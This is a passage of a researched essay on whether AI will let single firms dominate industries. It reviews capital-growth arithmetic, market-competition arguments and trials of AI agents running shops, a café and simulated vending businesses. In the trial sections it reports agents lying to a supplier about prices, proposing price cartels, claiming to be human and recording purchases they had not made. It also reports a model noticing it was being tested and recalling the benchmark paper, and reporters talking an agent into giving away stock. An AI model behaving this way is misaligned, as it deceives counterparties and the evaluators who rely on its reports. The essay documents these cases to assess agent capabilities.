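But producing most of the world's output also takes factories, machines and vehicles. Davidson estimates the world's stock of productive physical capital at $400 trillion, which Forethought explains in a footnote is four times the world's yearly output of about $100 trillion. No company could buy most of that, even if it spent $1 trillion a year. A company would instead have to build machines that build more machines, and overtake everyone else before a rival caught up in AI.

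Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, which is more than the $400 trillion elsewhere. Matching that $400 trillion takes log₂(400), or about 8.6, doublings. But Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any human job. At that rate the company would need about 8.6 years, far longer than a monopoly of months or a few years. The table varies the starting capital and the speed.

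| Starting capital | Doublings needed | At one a month | At one a quarter | At one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 10.6 | 10.6 months | 2.7 years | 10.6 years |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 8.6 months | 2.2 years | 8.6 years |
| $10 trillion | 5.3 | 5.3 months | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |

Having ten times as much money at the start saves only about three doublings, so the result depends mostly on how fast the company's capital doubles. Doubling in a month is extraordinarily fast. A motor factory and its robots would have to produce a second factory within a month, along with that factory's share of mines, power stations and roads. The calculation also assumes that everyone else's capital stays constant, but growth of 3 per cent a year would delay the company only slightly, from 8.6 years to nine.

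Davidson later decided that the essay had measured the company's lead from the wrong moment. The original reasoning was that once rivals also had AGI, their much larger stock of factories would let them learn faster from production, and the company would never catch up. But AGI may be followed by a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. A company that was months ahead would then still have much better AI than its rivals, and could use it to design better robots until those improvements ran out. In the discussion beneath *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, Davidson wrote that in the most plausible version the company would have a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that doubled in about a month, then faster. At one a month, the 10.6 doublings would take longer than six months, so each would have to take about 13 per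 cent less time than the one before. Davidson found the outcome more plausible than before but would still bet against it.

### What could stop it

In Forethought's growth model, larger economies grow faster because they can turn more output into AI systems and robots. A country that produces a quarter of world output therefore falls behind if the countries that produce the rest trade with one another. A company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital has about a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's total. It can overtake the rest of the world only by growing much faster, and it loses that advantage once others have similar AI.

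The company would also need things that other companies own. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson gave the example of ASML, the Dutch firm with a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the AI company's rival. One commenter replied that a company with superhuman AI could buy ASML, hack it or win over its suppliers. Davidson thought that ASML kept its most valuable data offline or in people's heads, and that starting again from its suppliers would take many months.

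Rivals could copy the company's technology. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. A single company can guard against this better than a country can, because it can refuse any sale that gives away too much, while a country's firms compete to sell. The same commenter argued that copying would also be too slow. If technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace and human engineers took months to understand a product, the copy would be obsolete by the time it appeared. Davidson accepted this for a world where rivals lacked comparable AI. But rivals might rent comparable AI from the leader's competitors, or catch up in software while the factories still had years of growth ahead.

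Governments are a more immediate obstacle. A company building that much industry could turn it to military use, so its own government would have strong reasons to step in, and foreign governments could tax whatever it built on their territory. Even regulators can limit an AI company's physical expansion. Cen and colleagues' map includes an agreement from August 2026 under which xAI must remove its temporary turbines in Mississippi by July 2027. Economic size doesn't guarantee domination, either. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment reminded Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dominate Russia because it has nuclear weapons.

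Even if no company outgrows the world, AI owners might still take most of the gains from trade. In an example from Forethought, an American AI system instructs German workers on how to build better robots in existing German factories. A monopoly AI company could charge nearly the full value of the advice, but if several companies competed, the factory's owners might keep most of the gain. Some commenters doubted that competition would have this effect, because very capable AI systems might coordinate instead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties, partly to prevent such a monopoly.

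For now, physical bottlenecks slow every AI company. The International Energy Agency reported in November 2026 that delays in grid connections were limiting the growth of data centres, as were shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. A company with self-copying robots could eventually build its own power stations and packaging plants, but to build the first ones it would need equipment from today's suppliers and would have to wait for delivery as other buyers do.

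## The case that markets will stay competitive and firms may shrink

People who expect markets to stay competitive can accept that AI agents will make large companies easier to run. They point out that small companies can also use agents to find suppliers, negotiate with them and check what they deliver, so buying would become easier at the same time as managing. They also doubt that a company can plan well without competitors, and many expect businesses to change too slowly for one firm to take over before others respond.

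### Agents that buy

Coase's transaction costs consist largely of the time people spend learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could do this work at very low cost.

Agents could also bargain more persistently than human buyers, who want to finish and get on with something else. An agent is limited only by computing power, so it can start early, negotiate with many sellers at once and keep going for months. Agents could reduce the disadvantage of buying something rarely, too. An assembler that orders a new production line once a decade faces a salesperson who negotiates such deals every week, but its agent could draw on millions of earlier transactions.

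Shahidi and colleagues predict "significant shifts" in what firms make and what they buy, but don't say in which direction. They also set superintelligence aside, so little in their chapter applies to a firm like the one Patel describes, staffed throughout by copies of its best workers.

Easier searching may not lower prices either. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Sellers may find new ways to hide their real prices from agents. Requests from agents may also overwhelm sellers. Employers already receive floods of job applications that AI helped write, and motor makers could have the same trouble if every assembler's agent asked every one of them for a quote. One remedy is to charge agents for requests, much as Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets its customers charge AI agents for reading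 their pages.

### Taking a package apart

Companies often buy services as a package because fitting the parts together themselves would be too much trouble. *Going Headless* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) examines what happens when an AI agent can do the fitting. The paper discusses "vertical AI firms", which sell specialised AI products to one profession or industry, such as accounting. The term is unrelated to vertical integration. Some founders and investors want these firms to "go headless" by giving up their own user interfaces and selling their expertise as separate services that a customer's agent can call on.

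Suppose our washing-machine assembler pays a specialist £100,000 a year to handle suppliers' invoices. The package reads each invoice, matches it to an order and a delivery, looks for signs of fraud and keeps the records that auditors need. Other companies sell the same four services separately for £15,000, £20,000, £10,000 and £25,000, or £70,000 in all. But their systems use different formats and make different mistakes, and the assembler would need £45,000 of staff time to connect them. Now suppose an agent can connect them for £8,000, including the time of the person who supervises it. (All these prices are invented.)

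| | Package | Parts connected by staff | Parts connected by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four services | £100,000 | £70,000 | £70,000 |
| Connecting them | included | £45,000 | £8,000 |
| Total | £100,000 | £115,000 | £78,000 |

The assembler cancels the package and saves £22,000 a year. The specialist can still sell the assembler one of the four services, or use its own agents to cut the price of the package below £78,000. The assembler hasn't shrunk, since it was already buying the service from outside. But if its own accounts department had been doing this work for £95,000, it would have a reason to close the department and buy the services for £78,000, unless agents could bring the department's costs down to that level too.

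The £8,000 may also be too low. Somebody has to tell the agent which invoices to pay, perhaps any bill under £5,000 from a known supplier. That instruction is now company policy, but it sits in a prompt that people may forget to update when the policy changes. Hydari and Muzaffar call the cost of finding, testing and updating such instructions "rule debt". They think packages will survive where customers pay for a judgement that someone has to answer for. An agent can draft an account reconciliation, but an audit opinion needs evidence, review and a signature. This boundary can move, as it did when regulators allowed automated investment advice while holding the advisers to their usual duties.

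*Going Headless* is less reassuring about concentration of power. Whoever runs the customer's agent decides which services it tries first, sees which ones customers keep using, and can build competing versions of the popular ones. Open technical standards don't prevent this. The assembler might end up with four small suppliers instead of a medium-sized one, all dependent on the same AI company for their orders. Larger companies can also buy small specialists. In May 2026, the business software company Coupa bought Rossum, one of Hydari and Muzaffar's examples of firms that read documents.

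### Why planners need competitors

Patel argues against a single "gigafirm" on the grounds that, even if owning everything were cheaper, such a firm might gradually lose touch with what its customers want. The argument comes from Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*.

Gwern distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Inside a company, managers and software act on quick, detailed measures such as the number of daily users. These help steer the company, but they are only proxies for success, and a company can score well on them while doing badly. Profit and loss are much harder to game, but they are slow and crude. A company makes millions of decisions and then goes bankrupt or doesn't, and a bankruptcy doesn't show which decisions were to blame. Gwern thinks a good system needs both kinds of feedback, with profit and loss correcting the quicker measures.

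One of Gwern's examples is the AI agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag, a team game. Learning from wins alone would have taken far too long, so during a match the agents learned from points, which came often. But an agent could pile up points while its team lost, so learning from points alone could have produced agents that were good at scoring but not at winning. Between matches, therefore, the training process replaced agents that kept losing with altered copies of better ones.

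In a conglomerate, this could go wrong if headquarters judges the motor factory by motors per hour, and the factory meets its target with motors that wear out after three years. An independent motor maker that did this would lose its orders. The conglomerate's own assembly line has to take the motors, so the mistake shows up only when households stop buying the washing machines, and by then its effect is hard to separate from those of the conglomerate's other decisions. If the conglomerate has also replaced every rival, households can't buy from anyone else, so even washing machine sales are a weak signal of the mistake.

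Gwern does not think planning is failing. Large companies already solve planning problems with millions of variables, and Gwern sees little sign that they will stop. Patel adds in *What fully automated firms will look like* that the balance may shift towards larger firms as AI improves, because they could copy whatever works and get feedback faster. A conglomerate could also imitate a market by giving more money and computing power to the departments that perform best, though headquarters would still have to choose how to measure performance.

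The argument is therefore good against the idea that one firm will own everything, but much weaker against the idea that five enormous firms will, since those could still take customers from one another. Bankruptcy is also slow. Gwern says a company as large as Sears, the American department store chain, can take decades to fail.

### What happened when communication got cheaper before

The cost of communicating has fallen several times before, and the most recent fall broke up many large companies. *The Likely Impact of AI on Vertical Integration* (2025), a post on Past Speaks, a business historian's blog, predicts from this history that AI will lead most industries to outsource more.

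Earlier technologies favored large firms, according to the historian Alfred Chandler. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), he argued that railways, the telegraph and the telephone let managers coordinate production better than markets could, which is why companies such as Standard Oil, DuPont and General Motors grew so large around 1900 and after. Standard Oil also saved money by owning its suppliers. According to a 2025 column on Advisor Perspectives, its founder, John D. Rockefeller, made his own barrels and owned the forest that supplied the wood. In 1888 this saved him $1.25 a barrel, or about $4.4 million a year on 3.5 million barrels.

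Then the trend reversed. The economist Richard Langlois argued in work published from around 2000 that Chandler's giants had been a temporary solution, suited to a time when markets were immature and communications poor. Computers and common standards made it practical to buy from specialists again, and companies that kept everything in-house fell behind. Gerald Davis's *The Vanishing American Corporation* (2016) dates the decline of the large integrated company in the United States from about 1980. Companies outsourced manufacturing, personnel work and even research. Davis gives causes besides technology, including investors who wanted flexibility and quick results, and describes the insecurity the decline brought to workers.

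This precedent is weaker than it looks. The telegraph and the computer both made information cheaper to move, yet the telegraph encouraged integration and the computer encouraged outsourcing. As with Coase's telephone, the outcome depends on whether the cost of using markets falls further than the cost of managing work inside a firm. *Past Speaks* follows an article by the economist Thierry Warin in expecting AI to do more for markets than for managers, and has "moderately high confidence" in its prediction. It expects the opposite in healthcare and defence, where someone must answer for mistakes, and among companies that supply AI infrastructure, where gains from data and learning compound. People who worry about AI owners have these infrastructure companies in mind. The Advisor Perspectives column goes further and expects much of business to return to the model of Henry Ford, whose company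 tried to do everything from the mine to the finished car.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over a long time.

They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers. Better models speed up invention but do much less for diffusion, which requires people to learn new habits and organisations, laws and professional rules to change. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the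 twentieth century, although the problems caused by the delay are obvious.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor defended the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with figures on how people used AI. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. But such delays can end quickly. The use of thinking models shot up when OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT began choosing the model for its users.

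If adoption is slow, the first AI-run assembler can't take all its rivals' customers in a year or two. That gives the rivals time to adopt the same agents and governments time to notice. Slow adoption would therefore weaken the prediction that companies must automate quickly or close.

In the 2025 newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Progress in 2026 has weakened this premise in particular. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of progress in one, judged by the earlier pace. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, as Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. People still direct much of this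 work, but researchers are no longer "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for this in a 2025 footnote, where they wrote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something of that kind breaks the pattern. He also conceded a good deal about jobs. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, which leaves humans the tasks nobody has defined yet. In the washing-machine chain, AI would then do most of the ordering, invoicing and scheduling.

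Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also report that in their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Results of this kind go out of date fast, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

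Slow adoption is also mainly a problem for existing organisations. A new motor maker that used agents from its first day would have no staff to retrain and no old habits to break. Shahidi and colleagues similarly distinguish markets that adapt to agents step by step from new ones designed around agents from the start. The new motor maker would still need a site, a power connection, safety certificates and customers who trusted its motors. Getting these would take time, but probably less than reorganising a company with 5,000 employees.

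### What has to be true

For markets to stay competitive in this way, several companies must sell agents of similar quality. Otherwise the assembler's £22,000 saving could go to whichever company supplies its agent. Shahidi and colleagues think agents will be cheap because anyone who has the software can copy it at almost no cost. But they leave open whether sellers will need to train their own foundation models. If sellers do, agents will come from as few companies as the models do. In March, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* that "two, maybe three" AI developers were becoming an oligopoly with the best models. Korinek and Vipra's count of 14 companies in 2024 was more encouraging, but it included every company that had beaten the original GPT-4, which was then 18 months old. Two or three suppliers might still compete hard on price, but they could avoid doing so more easily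 than 14 could.

Buyers must also be able to get what they need. An agent that can compare 500 motor makers helps little if the only good maker belongs to a rival, or if there isn't enough copper. Online marketplaces may refuse outside agents and make customers use the marketplace's own. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers, and warn that these agents may steer buyers towards whatever suits the marketplace.

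Finally, know-how has to spread between competitors. If one motor maker keeps its thirty years of failure records to itself, its rivals can hire equally clever agents and still make worse motors. Some knowledge may reach the AI companies instead. Contracts with business customers usually forbid an AI company to train on their data, but Hydari and Muzaffar point out that it can still see which outside services its agents use, where they fail and which results customers accept. It would learn this about every motor maker it served, while each motor maker learned only about itself.

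## Can AI systems run a whole business today?

A motor maker that used agents from its first day would need agents that could manage a business for months without ruining it. Most public trials of this come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI agents money and a real or simulated business to manage, then publishes the results. The agents have kept small businesses open, but few of those businesses have made money, and people have made more of the decisions than "AI-run" implies.

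### A shop in an office

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius looked for products, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

The first phase, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, went badly. Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes far below cost after employees goaded it, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of Andon's other agents had made a meaningful profit either, even though its team intervened regularly. One agent offered a customer credit for future purchases at happy-hour prices, in effect borrowing money on terrible terms.

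Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went better than the first. Anthropic moved Claudius from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius had no means of payment, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. By December the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. A simple requirement to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped a lot. It made Claudius's prices higher and its waiting times longer, but also more realistic.

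Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. This is a problem for Patel's idea of staffing a firm with copies of one excellent executive, because the copies would share the executive's weaknesses too. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

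The agents remained gullible. Claudius and Seymour were ready to fix a price for onions for January delivery until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered a colleague work as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 hourly wage was below California's minimum. When Anthropic handed the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave like their customers' friends. It concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human support.

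### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon moved on to running a physical shop with employees. Luna, the AI agent in charge of Andon Market, started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It had authority over opening hours and supplier contracts, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which Andon's founders thought unlikely. By September only $60,000 was left, and Slashdot, quoting the news site SFGate, reported that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. The shop had used up about $8,000 a month on average, though some of that presumably went on setting it up.

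Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*), but SFGate's reporter found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. The shop's first dismissal fits the reporter's account better. In August the shop dismissed a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It issued warnings and recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Andon is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, so it could hardly have left the decision to Luna.

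One shop assistant told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI, Luna, had a checklist. Luna monitors the shop through photographs, and it kept asking him to pick up an electrical cover set into the floor, which it mistook for a loose coaster. He still called it a "decent manager" because it was flexible when staff needed time off.

Andon's café in Stockholm, which also opened in April, uses an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) credits Mona with arranging electricity and internet access, advertising for staff, getting permits for outdoor seating and opening accounts with wholesalers. Mona did worse at daily management. It bought too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber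 gloves for a handful of employees, and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, when staff pointed out that there was no stove, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, where they expected the eggs to explode. Andon blamed the surplus supplies on the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, Mona no longer has access to it.

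By May the café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The barista is human*, 2026). But the café still wasn't making a profit in November. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

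Neither business has a human-run equivalent to compare it with, so we can't tell whether a good manager would have made money on the same site with the same budget. The cost of running the model may also matter less in a larger company. A washing-machine assembler with sales of £50 million a year could easily afford a bill that would use up all the takings of a café with ten customers a day, although the assembler would also need more computing. The forgotten orders are more worrying, because a motor factory that runs out of copper has to stop production.

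Petersson accepts that agents do best in simple businesses. About 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference in June, and tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a request backed by a forged letter from the hotel, so it seems to have been harder to fool than Claudius was in 2025. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

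### Companies that already had customers

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco start-up, bought existing businesses for its agents to run. In July 2026, it planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company and double the company's revenue within six months. AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the acquisition documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

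By 9 November, Skyfall's network of agents, Steve-001, was running three small digital businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one had risen by 127.7 per cent, while revenue at another was still 3 per cent below its level at purchase. Skyfall AI says revenue at the weaker business had been falling for five years before it steadied. The third business had joined only a week earlier.

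A human owner sets the goals, approves the most important decisions, and writes rules that sort Steve's proposed actions into four levels: do it, do it and notify the owner, ask first, or don't do it. For example, Steve might pay refunds of up to $30 by itself and ask about larger ones. Within these limits, Steve can change how its own agents work. During a website update, a marketing agent and an engineering agent kept passing the same task back and forth, partly because one of them lacked the access to finish it. Steve then changed its procedures so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

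Skyfall has the best financial results of these real-world trials, but they are hard to judge because the company supplied the figures itself and keeps the businesses anonymous. Its announcement doesn't give the starting revenue, so growth of 127.7 per cent could mean going from $1,000 a month to $2,277, or from $100,000 to $227,700. It doesn't give the profit either, and a company can raise its revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in.

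### Fifteen start-ups in 77 hours

Andon allowed no human help in its newest trial, which Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. On 30 November 2026, three AI models each launched five online businesses that they had devised themselves, with $1,000 for each business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email, and the agent in charge could create other agents to help. The agents couldn't contact strangers to find customers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

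All 15 businesses lost money. The totals below come from the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. All 15 agents ended with less than their initial $1,000, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them. The businesses had only three days, and most human founders would probably have lost money in that time too. But the 15 businesses made only 12 sales in total, which suggests that these models have trouble coming up with something people will buy and then attracting buyers. Skyfall's agents took over products that already had customers, which may explain much of the difference in results.

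### Simulated businesses

A simulation can put every model in the same market. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine over a long period. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. These failures were not clearly connected to when the context window filled up. This casts some doubt on the explanation for Mona's gloves, though Mona ran on a later model.

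Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the task more realistic. A model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its site and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It searches the internet for wholesalers and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones may go bankrupt, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. The scores below, from September 2026, are average final bank balances, including the original $500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results of four Arena games between the three models in its title.

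| Model | Balance when running alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Competition cut all three models' takings, and GPT-6 Sol's fell by 27 per cent. In earlier Arena games, Claude Opus 5 had tried to avoid this by proposing or joining price cartels. Deducting computing costs barely changes the ranking but narrows the gap at the top. A year's run costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After deducting that and the original $500, Astra made about $14,200 and Sol about $13,800. Computing took only a small part of the simulated income, whereas in Stockholm it often took all the income. The simulated machine had far more paying customers for each dollar of computing.

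Good human managers might do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times the best model's balance. That figure is an estimate of what is possible, not a person's actual score. Andon's trend line has the best score rising by $822 a month. At that rate, the leading model would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000, but one large improvement could get it there much sooner.

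A newer model doesn't always score higher. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and haggled weakly. It also suspected throughout that it was in a test, recalled details from the paper about the benchmark, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, so the result may underestimate how well it would run a real business. In the trial with real money a few weeks later, Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales.

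Skyfall published a different simulation, Mini Amusement Parks, in late 2025, in which players run a theme park much as in the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon. Stanciuc reports that people did several times better than the leading language-model agents. The test is older than every model in the table above, so the gap may have shrunk. Skyfall also had a commercial reason to look for such a gap, because it presents its own technology as a way to overcome the limits of language models.

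### The skills that integration needs

If our assembler wanted its agents to take over the supply chain, they would have to judge suppliers, negotiate, acquire companies and run factories. AI agents have had the most practice dealing with suppliers. The top models in Vending-Bench 2 get good prices by haggling persistently or by finding a cheaper wholesaler. At Andon Market, Luna arranged to sell some goods on consignment, so the shop pays for them only after a customer buys them. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening, mentions these deals as well as suppliers who stopped replying. The post is hardly an independent account, but the difficulty is easy to believe. Skill at finding and replacing suppliers is at least as useful to a firm that buys its motors as to one that wants to make them.

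The evidence on negotiation is better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. After a short interview with each person, the agents advertised, bargained and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants generally thought the terms were fair. Anthropic ran parallel versions in which some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one version, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

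People with weaker agents got worse deals without noticing. If the same happened between companies, a motor maker with a weaker agent could lose a little on every contract and blame the market. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and companies negotiating over motors would check the terms more carefully.

Some of the agents' success in negotiation comes from lying. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. Its current supplier had refused that price, but the new one matched it. A human buyer might try the same trick. The lie would be riskier in the washing-machine chain, where the assembler and the motor maker may deal with each other for ten years and the deceived company would have time to find out.

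Agents have shown much less ability to acquire companies. Skyfall planned to have people sign the acquisition, and it has set aside $2 million to buy five more start-ups. Rocketable, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, also buys software businesses to run with agents, but its human founder looks for the sellers. An undated web page in the voice of Bengt, one of Andon Labs' agents, mentions assessing a partnership with a games company for possible "acquisition structures" but doesn't report a purchase. To buy a motor maker, an agent would have to estimate its value, find its hidden debts and persuade the owner to sell. None of these trials tested an agent on all three tasks.

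None of the AI-run businesses in these trials took over a supplier, either. The nearest thing to vertical integration happened in Project Vend, where the shop sold tungsten cubes with engraved logos. The cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after Andon's people bought a laser etching machine and brought the engraving in-house. This was internal growth on a tiny scale, though Claudius didn't have the means to pay for the machine.

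The trials provide almost no evidence about physical production, because people made the coffee, stocked the shelves and delivered the goods. Petersson joked that there is "no API for a coffee maker", meaning no interface through which software can operate one. A factory might be easier for an agent to operate because software already controls many of its machines. But one agent ordered eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and mistakes like that could be far more expensive in a motor factory.

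### When could a whole firm be automated?

Forecasts of when companies will be automated range from the present day to 2040, partly because forecasters define automation differently. Petersson counts a company as automated if AI makes the decisions, even if people still do physical work. In June 2026 Petersson said this was zero years away for a vending-machine company, perhaps two years away for a company like Walmart and perhaps five for health care. Petersson expects regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world to cause more delay than any lack of intelligence in the AI.

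Even the estimate for vending machines is debatable. Petersson told Lichtenberg that people probably couldn't do much better than Andon's real machine, but Andon estimates that people could do about four times as well as its simulated one. Andon also has an interest in optimistic forecasts, because in September it opened a waiting list for Pion, its platform for handing a company over to agents.

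The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one AI company. AI could become this capable before any washing-machine assembler lets agents make its decisions.

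The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040. Full automation presumably requires AI and robots to be doing the work, not merely to be capable of it. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve explosively and become better than any human expert before 2029. That forecast is closer to the AI Futures Project's than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest, but the two still differ considerably because the AI Futures Project gave a higher probability and an earlier deadline.

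An AI-run assembler could still have 2,000 people on its assembly line, so Petersson's forecast for a company like Walmart is the most relevant of the three. However, it is also the least precise and has the least evidence.

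## Will AI make it cheaper to own a supplier than to buy from one?

Even if AI agents could run a motor factory well, the washing-machine assembler would still have to decide whether to own one. Agents could make its own factory cheaper to manage, but they could also make outside suppliers cheaper to deal with. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the most precise argument that AI will favor ownership. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot, such as a shopkeeper who knows what spare stock could cover an interruption in supplies. If AI can collect and process such knowledge, Hayek's objection to central control is much weaker, for companies as well as for governments.

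### A headquarters and two managers

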